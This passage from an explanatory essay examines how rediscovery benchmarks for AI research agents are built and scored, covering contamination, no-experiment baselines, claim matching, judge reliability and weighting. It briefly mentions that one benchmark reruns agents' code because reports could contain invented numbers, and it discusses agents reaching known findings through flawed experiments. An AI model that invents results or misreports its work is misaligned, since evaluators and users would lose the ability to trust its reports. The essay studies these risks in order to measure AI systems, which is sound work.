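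Du and Chung's best argument that the models didn't simply know the answers is that other systems did badly with the same models. AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the sub-findings on the puzzle task, depending on which of the three models it used. Du and Chung add that the models also failed to produce most of the findings when asked directly, though they give no figures.

This makes memory alone an unlikely explanation, but Station might be better at drawing out vague memories. At regular intervals, its agents review their own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert, following a prompt drawn at random from a pool. Some of these prompts instruct the model to recall how a human researcher solved a similar problem, which could lead a model that had read the source paper to remember it.

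When Du and Chung removed these reviews, together with a supervising agent that discourages changes of direction, recovery on the puzzle task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They attribute the drop to less persistent research, and their records of how long agents stuck with a project support that. The drop could also be partly due to losing reviews that drew on memory of the source paper. Du and Chung have published all the agents' dialogues, so someone could search the reviews for signs of that paper.

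Station's two exploratory tasks provide the evidence that memory can't explain. One concerned "subliminal learning," in which a model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the trait. Station's agents trained the second model through an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and found that the trait transferred best when the adapter was of intermediate size. Human researchers reported the same pattern in June 2026, five months after the latest of the agents' training cutoffs.

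This match is free of contamination, but Du and Chung had no list of expected findings for the exploratory tasks. They looked for related work after seeing the agents' results, which gave many chances for a match and makes this one weaker evidence. A later study also found that the pattern disappears with better tuning and enough training data, so the agents and the human researchers may have found the same quirk of the setup.

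### Using unpublished results

Testers can avoid the problems with dates by using unpublished results. The shadow evaluations use papers still in preparation, and AI companies use private research problems.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one such test. An outside group gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine learning task whose solution depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found two.

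Nobody had timed people on the full task, but a simplified version suggested that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the four insights. The model missed the fourth and didn't complete the task. The reasons given are poor judgment about the quality of its own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses, overconfident conclusions and a tight time limit.

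The result is more trustworthy than a match with a published paper, because the model can't have read the solution. But it concerns a single task, and Anthropic notes that it may have been especially easy to automate because it was well defined, gave fast and clear feedback, and depended little on other code or earlier research. Readers also can't see the five insights, so they have to rely on the testers' judgment that these were hard to find.

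OpenAI built a related test from 41 real bugs in its internal experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. The test also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments that OpenAI's researchers had previously found. These six are rediscovery tests in the sense used here because the model isn't told what to look for, although each finding is a fault in one experiment, not a general fact. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on the debugging problems but still solved only some of the difficult ones.

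When a company tests its own model on its own private results, it has to keep those results out of the model's training data as well as off the web. Outsiders can't check that it did, and they can't repeat the test unless the company publishes the tasks, which would then become training data for the next model.

### When part of the answer is already public

Anthropic calls the data for another test in the same system card, on designing RNA sequences, "unpublished and therefore uncontaminated." That inference is fair for laboratory measurements but less safe for a finding, because most findings build on earlier work and an agent may only have to work out the last step.

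The best-known example comes from bacterial genetics. In 2025, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating language models that reads scientific literature and proposes hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how identical pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria in virus-like shells, end up in very different species. They had found the answer through years of work but had not yet published it. The DNA builds its own shell but uses tails from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Within two days, the co-scientist proposed the same explanation and ranked it first among its hypotheses.

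News reports presented this as a machine solving in two days what had taken scientists a decade. *New Scientist* then pointed out that the same team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses, and that the system had been given that paper. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. The researchers had missed this step for years, so it was not trivial, but it was much smaller than solving the whole problem from the start.

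Comparing two days with a decade is also misleading because most of the decade went into experiments, and the co-scientist ran none. It proposed the hypothesis that the laboratory had already shown to be right. The case is therefore closer to guessing a research idea from the literature than to rediscovering a finding by experiment.

Even when a finding was unpublished at the time the model was trained, testers should list what was already public, including earlier papers by the same authors, and work out how much of the answer was left to discover. In machine learning, often little is left, because several groups tend to work on the same question at once and release preprints within months of one another.

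### Models trained only on old text

One could also train a model only on data from before some past year, instead of looking for findings newer than an existing model. Every later discovery could then serve as a held-out finding, and the test would never go out of date.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version, described in *The Free Press Journal* in October 2026. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of whether a system has the full range of human cognitive abilities.

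The proposal avoids the uncertainty about recent cutoffs but has other difficulties. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models are trained on, so the system might fail because it is a weak model and not because it lacks creativity. Old text is also hard to date. A scanned book from 1905 may contain a preface from 1960, and one overlooked textbook could reveal the theory. Developers would also need example questions and good answers to train the model to follow instructions, and present-day people or models would have to write them.

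Part of the answer was also public in 1911. Einstein had published in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used this to predict that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit doesn't quite fit Newton's theory. It would have been extraordinary for a system to get from there to general relativity, but like the co-scientist, it would have been building on what others had already found.

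The same approach would suit machine learning findings in some ways. A model trained on text from before July 2023 could attempt the *Lost in the Middle* task without remembering the paper, and unlike a physics model with a 1911 cutoff, it could run the decisive experiment itself. Models with cutoffs before July 2023 already exist, but they are much weaker agents than current ones. To test a current design, a developer would have to retrain it from scratch on the older text, at great expense, and exclude every document that describes later work.

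## What can be reached without running an experiment

An agent that has never read *Lost in the Middle* might still guess that accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as the relevant information moves through the input. Psychologists have long known that people who hear a list of words recall the first and last ones best, and a model that has read about this might expect the same pattern in language models. That would be a prediction from general knowledge, whereas an agent can remember the result only if it has already seen it. An agent establishes the result by evidence only if its conclusion depends on the outcome of its experiment, so that it would have reported a flat line if accuracy had been the same at every position.

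Choosing papers published after the training cutoff prevents a model from remembering most findings, but it may still be able to predict them. To measure how much prediction contributes to a score, testers need a no-experiment baseline, the score a model gets by stating the finding it expects without running anything.

### Guessing biomedical findings from the question

The clearest measurement comes from *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), which collected 2,131 biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each paper analyzed existing data, such as a national health survey, and made one main claim that a program could check. Li and colleagues turned each paper into a neutral question and gave GPT-6 Sol only that question. The model predicted the direction of the effect and whether it would be statistically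 significant (too large to put down to chance). It also gave a numerical estimate and reported whether it recognized the finding.

GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings and was unsure about the rest. Yet among the papers that found an effect, it matched both direction and significance 83% of the time. For the findings it reported as unknown, the rate was 81%. The rate was about the same for papers from July, August and September. Its numerical estimate fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, in 52% of cases.

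The 83% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only papers with a significant effect. A guesser who always answered "significant" and picked the direction at random would have matched about half of them. On null findings, where the paper found no effect, GPT-6 Sol matched only 16% and predicted a significant effect for 61%. Journals publish far more positive results than null ones, and the model's guesses have the same bias. But null findings made up only about 6% of the papers, so the model's match rate over both groups is still about 79%.

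Results were easier to guess for some kinds of study than for others. GPT-6 Sol matched 87% of the effects found in NHANES, a US health survey that researchers have analyzed thousands of times, but only 62% of those from studies that use genetic variants to look for causes. Li and colleagues note that the most heavily used sources are the most predictable. Another link between body fat and disease in a familiar survey may be new to the literature, but most well-read people would expect it.

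### What access to data added

Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 25 tasks from these papers. They gave lower priority to the findings that GPT-6 Sol had guessed, used a model to screen the remaining papers for clear and checkable results, and dropped those whose data they couldn't obtain. The agent gets a question and the name of a public data source. It has to download the raw data, read the documentation, reconstruct the study population and choose a statistical method. It can search earlier literature but not the source paper. Each run can last up to 90 minutes.

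A program passes an answer if its main estimate falls inside the paper's confidence interval. When the finding is only that two things are associated, the answer must match the direction and significance. Eight models each attempted every task three times with data and tools and three times with neither. The table shows the average share of tasks they passed.

| Model | Without data or tools | With data and tools | Gain in points |
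|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

Access to data and tools raised the pass rate by 47 points on average. But GPT-6 Astra passed half of the tasks without any data, even after Li and colleagues had demoted the questions that a similar model could guess. Someone who saw only its 94.7% pass rate with data and tools would badly overestimate how much of that came from analysis.

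Li and colleagues also compared the answers claim by claim. With data, the models corrected between 69% and 84% of the claims they had guessed wrong and rarely abandoned a correct guess. This is good evidence that the agents changed their minds because of what they found, but the data may not be solely responsible. The same runs also gave the agents access to earlier literature, which could have improved their guesses. Runs with the literature but no data would separate the two effects.

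Whether an agent passes also doesn't always reflect the quality of its analysis. In a task on magnesium and depression, GLM 5.3 calculated almost exactly the published numbers and correctly concluded in its report that there was no significant association. But it then entered "negative" as the direction in the answer form, which didn't match the paper's null result. In another task, on the share of hospital costs that goes to administration, the same model used the wrong column of the accounts for its main answer and reported a figure close to the paper's only as a secondary check.

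### Predicting machine learning experiments

FIRE-Bench has no comparable runs without experiments, and Du and Chung gave no figures for what their models could state without running any. The closest evidence in machine learning comes from studies in which models forecast the results of experiments.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to programs for eight past machine learning competitions, then implemented the changes and measured the scores. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to lower it. Five models then saw the original program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and the others did so for 69% to 78%. All five were worse at predicting the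 size of the effect, and they underestimated large effects. Even Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes.

The 82% is close to the 83% from biomedicine, and random guessing would give about 50% in both cases. But the 82% was for ordinary engineering changes that models had proposed. Published findings may be harder to predict, since reviewers tend to favor unexpected results.

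In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two competing methods from the same published paper to a language model and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method had appeared after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 with a tool for searching older papers chose correctly 52% of the time. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77%.

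Wen and colleagues describe the models without extra training as no better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how a model guesses. They asked about every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use the same rule in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* and point out that a model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%. A model that always chose the longer description would give the same answer both times and might score 50% without judging the ideas' merits. A score of 52% therefore leaves open whether GPT-4.1 had any useful ability to compare ideas before the extra training.

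The further training clearly helped, but it's less clear how far the skill extends. Mule and colleagues trained a small, eight-billion-parameter model that scored 77.1% on pairs from language research, against 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, taken from papers published since 2024, both scored about 46%. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it chose correctly in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

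Wen and colleagues asked groups of five language researchers about 45 pairs. The majority vote was right for 48.9% of them, against 64.4% for the trained system. The difference is only seven pairs, but it suggests that a model can predict some findings that specialists find hard to foresee, so testers can't rely on their own sense of surprise when they choose papers.

Models predict results best when they have records of similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from changes to how models are trained or run. They measured how well the predicted ranking agreed with the real one, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average score was 0.51 from general knowledge alone and 0.77 when the model also saw the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. An agent in a rediscovery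 test can similarly predict later results from its first few runs, so it may stop before it has tested its conclusion properly.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first fifth of several training runs and a description of a code change that would take effect later. In this narrow setting, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end up better in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead at that point would have been right only 46% of the time.

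Questions about the natural sciences can be much harder. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which ask for a number or an explanation. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. To learn which findings are easy to guess, a tester therefore has to collect and grade a model's guesses rather than just ask the model.

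### Guessing the idea from the bibliography

Reconstruction, the test of research ideas described earlier, involves no experiments, so its score is a kind of no-experiment baseline. Chen and colleagues used 643 papers, 120 in machine learning and the rest in astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics. The score, called the match rate, is the average share of a model's five hypotheses that the judge model accepts.

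Seven models working alone had match rates between 3.4% and 15.0%, depending on the model and the field. Chen and colleagues then combined the four best models. Each proposed five hypotheses, the models reviewed one another's proposals, and a tournament picked five of the 20. This pipeline's match rate averaged 36.0% across the six fields. On papers that became public after March 22, 2026, the latest estimated cutoff among the models, it averaged 31.1%.

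Machine learning was the hardest field. Single models matched between 3.4% and 8.2%, and the pipeline matched 22.9%. The pipeline matched 19.7% on the 35 machine learning papers from after March 22.

Much of the pipeline's advantage could come from choosing among more candidates. Suppose two of the 20 hypotheses match the paper. Keeping five at random gives an average match rate of 10%, but keeping both matches among the five gives 40%, even though the hypotheses themselves are no better. To see how much selection alone could achieve, Chen and colleagues used the judges' verdicts to pick the best of the original hypotheses. Over all 643 papers, the 20 candidates had an average match rate of 12.6%. Picking the best five would have raised this to 44.5%, well above the pipeline's 35.6% on the same papers.

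The pipeline also matched few papers that a single model would have missed. It produced at least one match for 57.1% of papers, compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field. In machine learning, the figures were 40.1% and 38.9%. So a single model with five guesses matches the idea of about two in five machine learning papers, and the pipeline mainly produces more versions of the right idea.

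The judges disagreed a lot about the pipeline's hypotheses. In machine learning, the standard deviation between judges was 6.0 points around the average of 22.9%, and in the other fields it was between 8.5 and 11.4 points. The Claude and GPT judges accepted more matches than Kimi and GLM did. Judges agreed more about the single models' hypotheses, probably because weak hypotheses are easy to reject. The pipeline's hypotheses were also about twice as long, which gave judges more text in which to find a match. Chen and colleagues haven't yet compared the judges' verdicts with human ones.

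One of their examples shows that a proposal can match a paper's idea without reaching its finding. The hidden paper, *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 proposed training models on random data to measure their capacity in bits per parameter, and every judge accepted the match. But the proposal contained no estimate, which a rediscovery test would require. The paper had also been public since May 2025, well before Kimi K3's estimated cutoff, so the model may have remembered it.

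Earlier tests of this kind gave the model more help. MOOSE-Chem, in chemistry, and ResearchBench, which covers twelve disciplines, have a model regenerate a known paper's hypothesis from background and inspirations that curators derived from the paper itself. By selecting inspirations for a known idea, the curators have already done part of the work of finding it. Chen and colleagues instead give the model the whole earlier bibliography, which reveals less but still reveals something, because whoever chose the references knew what the paper would propose.

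### Correcting a score for guessing

If a tester has measured the no-experiment baseline, a simple formula removes it from the score:

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score, $b$ is the baseline, and $c$ is the share that the agent got right by experiment among the findings it couldn't guess. This is the earlier formula for memory, solved for $a$, with guessed findings in place of remembered ones.

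Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on questions for which the baseline is 0.83, the rate at which GPT-6 Sol guessed the non-null biomedical findings:

$$c = \frac{0.90 - 0.83}{1 - 0.83} = \frac{0.07}{0.17} \approx 0.41$$

An apparently excellent score of 90% then means that the agent reached about 41% of the findings that it couldn't have guessed.

Forecasters use the same idea when they compare a forecast with a simple default. Zhao, Li and colleagues score a prediction as one minus the ratio of its error to that of a forecast that repeats the last observed value. If these errors are $1 - s$ and $1 - b$ respectively, their formula becomes the one above.

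The correction assumes that the agent keeps its correct guesses after running experiments. If bad experiments led it to abandon 5% of them, its score from guessing would fall to 0.83 × 0.95 ≈ 0.79. To reach 0.90, it would then have to get about 66% of the findings it had not guessed correctly, so the formula's 41% would be too low. Such reversals were rare in BioStudyBench, but an agent that often makes mistakes in its experiments could abandon more of its correct guesses.

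The baseline also has to come from the same model, on the same questions, with the same grading. A small error in a high baseline changes the corrected score a lot. With the score still at 0.90, a baseline of 0.80 gives a corrected score of 50%, and a baseline of 0.86 gives 29%. The formula suits answers that are simply right or wrong. When answers earn partial credit for separate claims, it's safer to report both scores and their difference.

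For the BioStudyBench pass rates, the correction gives 89% for GPT-6 Astra, 91% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 42% for Qwen3.8 27B. Astra and Gemini had the same score with data, but Gemini guessed fewer of the findings without it. Astra may have analyzed the data just as carefully on the tasks it could have guessed, but its score can't show this.

### Why surprising findings are useful and risky

Testers can also lower the baseline by choosing findings that models don't expect. *TasteVal* (2026) argues that a researcher who can accurately predict an outcome doesn't need to run the experiment, so experiments with unexpected findings are also the ones most worth running. Null results often work well because models tend to predict an effect. Huang and colleagues' finding that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning also works well, because it contradicts what many people would assume.

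Surprising findings are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 plausible hypotheses, half of which are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true effects and wrongly report an effect in 5% of the other cases. They get 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so 94% of their positive findings are true. If they instead test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which only 100 are true, they get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones. Only 64% of the positive findings are then true, even though the experiments have the same detection and error rates.

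An agent that investigates one of the 45 false findings and correctly reports no effect would be marked wrong, while an agent that reports the published effect because of a similar mistake would get credit. Choosing tasks only for surprise could therefore penalize good research.

Testers could wait until other researchers have confirmed a surprising result, but by then newer models may have been trained on it. Large samples make a result more reliable. Under Li and colleagues' screening instructions, a null result counted as strong only if the study had at least 1,000 participants and a reasonably narrow confidence interval. In machine learning, testers have the better option of rerunning the source paper's experiment themselves, with more data and several random starting points, before they use its finding to grade an agent.

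## Scoring a match and crediting partial answers

An agent ends its run by writing a few paragraphs, and the source paper states its finding in different words. To score the agent, testers need one rule for deciding when two statements count as the same finding and another for how much credit to give a partial match.

### Comparing conclusions claim by claim

For FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues follow a method that Ru, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *RAGChecker* (2024) to grade systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It has three steps:

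1. The testers take a reference text from the source paper: the caption of the target figure or table and the prose that describes its result.
2. A language model, GPT-5.2, splits both the reference text and the agent's conclusion into atomic claims. Each one makes a single assertion about a number, a direction or a comparison.
3. GPT-5.2 then acts as judge. It checks whether each of the agent's claims is entailed by a reference claim, meaning that it must be true if the reference claim is true.

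An agent claim with no match is a false positive, and a reference claim that the agent never made is a false negative. Three measures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched agent claims}}{\text{all agent claims}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched reference claims}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

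F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

Suppose the reference text for *Lost in the Middle* contains four claims: accuracy is high when the answer passage comes first, it is high when the passage comes last, it is lowest in the middle, and with 20 or more passages the lowest accuracy is worse than with no passages at all. An agent makes six claims:

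| Agent's claim | Matches a reference claim? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is highest when the answer comes early | Yes |
| Accuracy is lowest in the middle | Yes |
| Accuracy rises again at the end | Yes |
| Accuracy falls by half a point per position on average | No |
| Most wrong answers come from a distractor | No |
| Users should put the most relevant passage first | No |

Three of the six agent claims match, so precision is 0.50. They cover three of the four reference claims, so recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.60.

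The three unmatched claims count against the agent even if they are true. Without them, its precision would have been 1.0 and its F1 0.86. The method therefore rewards short conclusions that stay close to the question, and an agent can lose points by adding useful detail.

### How splitting changes the score

The result also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. Suppose it divides "accuracy is lowest in the middle" into three claims, one each for stacks of 10, 20 and 30 passages. The reference text now has six claims, but the agent tested only stacks of 20. A lenient judge might credit the agent's general statement for all three sizes, while a strict one might credit only the claim about 20. The extractor could also have split the claim that the agent missed.

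| How the reference text is split | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original claims | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Matched claim in three parts, all credited | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Matched claim in three parts, one credited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Missed claim in three parts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent's experiment and report are the same in every row.

The way the extractor splits the real reference text can easily change an agent's score. The text says that models are better at using information at the very beginning or end of the input. An agent that noticed only the advantage at the beginning gets no credit if the extractor treats this as one claim, but gets half if the extractor splits it in two. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which the way a text was split affected the results of checking it, and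 splitting did not help consistently across short and long texts or weak and strong checkers.

Wang and colleagues use the same extractor and instructions for every agent, so comparisons between agents on one task are reasonably fair. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because the difference between a score of 60 on one paper and 50 on another may come from how each paper's captions are written.

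### A list fixed in advance

Du and Chung fixed their lists of sub-findings before any Station run, so they do not split the reference text at grading time. The lists have 11 items for the box-pushing puzzle, 12 for the structure of language model outputs and 10 for memory in recurrent networks.

The judge model, GPT-5.5, reads the source paper, the task and the agents' final report. For each sub-finding, it must find the strongest supporting quotation in the report before giving a score of 0 or 1. A sub-finding scores 1 only if the report states substantively the same thing, gives evidence for that specific claim and doesn't contradict it elsewhere. A partly stated sub-finding scores 0, so agents earn partial credit only by fully recovering some of the sub-findings.

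Each run's score is the average of nine gradings. At the end of a run, a separate agent writes three reports from the same research records, and the judge grades each report three times. In one puzzle run, for example, the four sub-findings about reading future moves from the network's internal activity scored 97.2%, or 35 of 36 judgments. Averaging evens out luck in the writing and the judging, but not in the research, because all nine gradings come from the same experiments. Du and Chung therefore ran each task three times.

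Station's score is a form of recall and doesn't measure precision. A report of about 8,000 words can contain many trivial or mistaken claims without lowering its score, unless they contradict a sub-finding. The systems that Du and Chung compared with Station also had to write at least 8,000 words, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But a Station score of 70% isn't equivalent to a FIRE-Bench F1 of 70, because F1 also takes precision into account.

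A fixed list makes grading more consistent, but the score depends on whoever wrote the list. Du and Chung acknowledge that choosing the main findings is subjective, and have published their lists. Three of the 11 puzzle items describe the method more than the result. One requires the agents to read the network's plans with a probe that covers one small area of the board at a time. Another requires them to test their interventions on levels with both a short and a long solution. Agents that established the same facts in another way would lose these points.

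### How reliable the judges are

Wang and colleagues report a human check of their claim extractor on a third of their instances. A person and the extractor each split the same agent conclusions into claims, and annotators compared the two lists. Nearly all of the extractor's claims had a counterpart on the person's list (precision 0.95), but the extractor missed about one in seven of the person's claims (recall 0.86), for an F1 of 0.89. The check covers only this splitting step, though Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that their automated scores approximate human judgment.

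Wang and colleagues report no similar check of whether the judge matched claims to the source papers correctly. Ru and colleagues tested the whole method against people's preferences in 280 pairs of answers, but these answered ordinary questions rather than stating conclusions from experiments.

One published example suggests that even the splitting step is less reliable than these figures imply. For the agent that reported a U-shape on *Lost in the Middle*, the person listed three claims: the early advantage, the low middle and the mild rebound at the end. The extractor found the first two, but its third claim was a recommendation to put key content at the beginning. The annotators accepted this as a match for the rebound and gave the extractor a perfect score. But the extractor had omitted the rebound, which is half of the U-shape, so the agent could have lost credit for something it had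 reported.

The best evidence on the matching step comes from a medical benchmark, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). It used the same kind of claim-by-claim comparison to grade answers against systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Two experts judged whether a review supported each claim in an answer, contradicted it, or did neither, and they agreed on 69% of the claims. They agreed 83% of the time on whether an answer covered each claim in the review's conclusion.

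The judge model agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other (69.5% and 85.4% on average), but the experts disagreed about nearly a third of the precision labels. Machine learning findings may be easier to match than medical conclusions. Even so, when an agent makes only six claims, changing one label moves its precision by about 17 points.

Du and Chung tested the complete judgment, including the match and the evidence, only on the puzzle task. An author of the source paper graded six reports, two each from Station, AI Scientist-v2 and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, without knowing which system had written each report or how the judge had scored it. Each report was graded on 11 sub-findings, and the majority vote of three automated gradings agreed with the author on 64 of the 66 judgments (97.0%).

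This is a strong result, although some of the agreement was easy. The other two systems recovered few of the puzzle sub-findings on average, so most of the 44 judgments on their reports were probably clear noes. Even if both disagreements were about Station's reports, agreement on those reports would be 20 out of 22, or 91%. The assessor also wasn't entirely independent. Chung is a co-author of the source paper, so the assessor was either Chung or one of Chung's co-authors. The blinding guards against favoring Station, but an outsider might have read the sub-findings differently.

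### What should count as partly right

In FIRE-Bench, an agent that gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong loses credit mainly when the reference text includes a number. The reference text for *Lost in the Middle* includes no figure, only the statement that performance drops significantly in the middle, so an agent that finds a much smaller drop than the paper reports can still match it.

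If the size of the drop had to match, the tester would have to decide how to measure it. The agent's drop from 53.4% to 42.7% is 10.7 percentage points, or a fifth of the starting accuracy, and either figure might be compared with the published drop, which could exceed 20%.

The confidence-interval rule that Li and colleagues use in BioStudyBench is clear, but it makes the tolerance depend on how precise the original study was. Suppose two papers report a 10-point drop, one with an interval from 1 to 19 and the other from 9 to 11. An agent that measures a 3-point drop passes on the first and fails on the second, though its result is 7 points from the reported estimate in both cases.

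The credit for a partial answer should depend on the question. If the question is how position affects accuracy, the main finding is the shape of the curve, and an agent that gets the shape right should get most of the credit. But an agent that reports a drop of 1 point instead of 20 has missed the finding if the question is whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice, even though it got the direction right.

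An agent may also observe an effect correctly without finding its cause. In *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), agents design experiments for simulated laboratories based on real laboratory records. In one case, a sugar test on oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the transfer of one microliter of sample, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount. The laboratory already knew the readings were low, so describing the problem correctly was worth very little.

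For other questions, an observation is an advance even without an explanation. In the puzzle task, showing that the network's internal activity predicts its later moves is already a finding. Showing that this activity guides the moves takes a further experiment, in which the agent changes the activity and checks whether the plan changes too. Du and Chung list these as separate sub-findings. Station's agents recovered 99.1% of those about prediction and 60.5% of those about intervention, a difference that a single yes-or-no grade would have hidden.

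Some graders add a category for partial matches. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, has its judge mark each reference fact as present, partial, missing or incorrect, and then grade the whole answer from 1 to 5. An answer that only lists plausible genes without explanation gets a 2, because it looks like general biological knowledge rather than a result from the data. The low grade also limits the credit an agent can earn by guessing. But "partial" is vague, and two judges may apply it differently.

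The hardest case to score is a correct conclusion from a flawed experiment. For example, an agent might test the middle position with 30 passages and the first and last positions with 10. It might then find, as the paper does, that accuracy is lowest in the middle, but the longer inputs could have caused the whole drop. FIRE-Bench, which compares only conclusions, would give it full credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their benchmark.

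Station's requirement for evidence helps only if the report describes the experiment honestly and the judge notices the flaw. Testers for *PAPERBENCHX*, the replication benchmark, rerun the submitted code from scratch and count only those results, rather than accepting the agent's final report as proof. Rerunning the code would expose invented numbers, but the badly designed position experiment would produce the same misleading result.

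Wan and Zhu use one set of items to grade whether the report gives the correct answer and another to grade whether the agent reached it from evidence obtained during the run. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) grades only the evidence behind the claims an agent chooses to make, not whether they match the published finding. The four coding agents it tested earned about 35 of 45 points for evidence that others could trace and check, but only about 2 of 15 for testing controls, the comparisons that rule out other explanations. A grader would therefore often have had no control experiment to show whether the conclusion was sound.

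Scoring the conclusion and the evidence separately seems best for rediscovery tests. An agent can reach a known finding for the wrong reason, but the same habits will mislead it on an unanswered question.

### Weighting the parts

Station's puzzle task shows how much the choice of weights matters. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 sub-findings, or 75.8%. They missed the finding that the network plans both forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. This is arguably the most interesting of the 11, because it describes how the network searches for a solution and not just that it looks ahead.

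With equal weights, this omission lowers the score by 9.1 points, the same as failing to use the right kind of probe. The table shows how the score changes if the finding is given more weight, assuming it received no credit in any grading.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All 11 sub-findings count equally | 75.8% |
| Planning in both directions counts three times as much as any other | 64.1% |
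| Planning in both directions counts five times as much as any other | 55.6% |
| All 11 sub-findings required | 0% |

Weighting the three groups of sub-findings equally barely changes the result (74.5%), because the groups are nearly the same size. Only a decision about this particular finding changes the result much.

Weighting findings by importance comes closest to how a researcher would read the report. *PAPERBENCHX* uses such weights for its checklists. But experts will disagree about whether planning in both directions is worth three times or five times as much as another finding. The weights also have to be fixed before the runs, because a tester who sets them after seeing the results can raise or lower a system's score.

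All-or-nothing scoring avoids giving a high score to an agent that missed the main finding. Wan and Zhu use a limited version that allows partial credit but marks a few items in each task as core, and the whole run scores 0 if any core item gets less than full credit. In EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues apply a similar rule to mechanisms that violate the field's basic assumptions.

Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a report contains all 11 sub-findings, and the judge has a 97% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it recognizes all of them is

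$$0.97^{11} \approx 0.72$$

More than a quarter of perfect reports would then score 0. When a core item gets full credit, Wan and Zhu check it twice more and withdraw the credit if either check fails. This catches undeserved credit, but it also gives the judge more chances to reject a correct answer.

A contradiction can also lower a score more than an omission does. Jung and colleagues multiply the share of claims that the reference supports by the share that it doesn't contradict. In the example where three of the agent's six claims matched, precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.50 × 5/6 ≈ 0.42 if the reference contradicted one of the others, and to 0.25 if it contradicted all three. FIRE-Bench, by contrast, scores an irrelevant remark the same as a claim that is the opposite of the finding.

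Equal weights are probably the best default because they are simple and hard to manipulate, as long as testers also name the sub-findings the agent missed. Readers who care most about planning in both directions can then judge the 75.8% for themselves.

### What an average over runs hides

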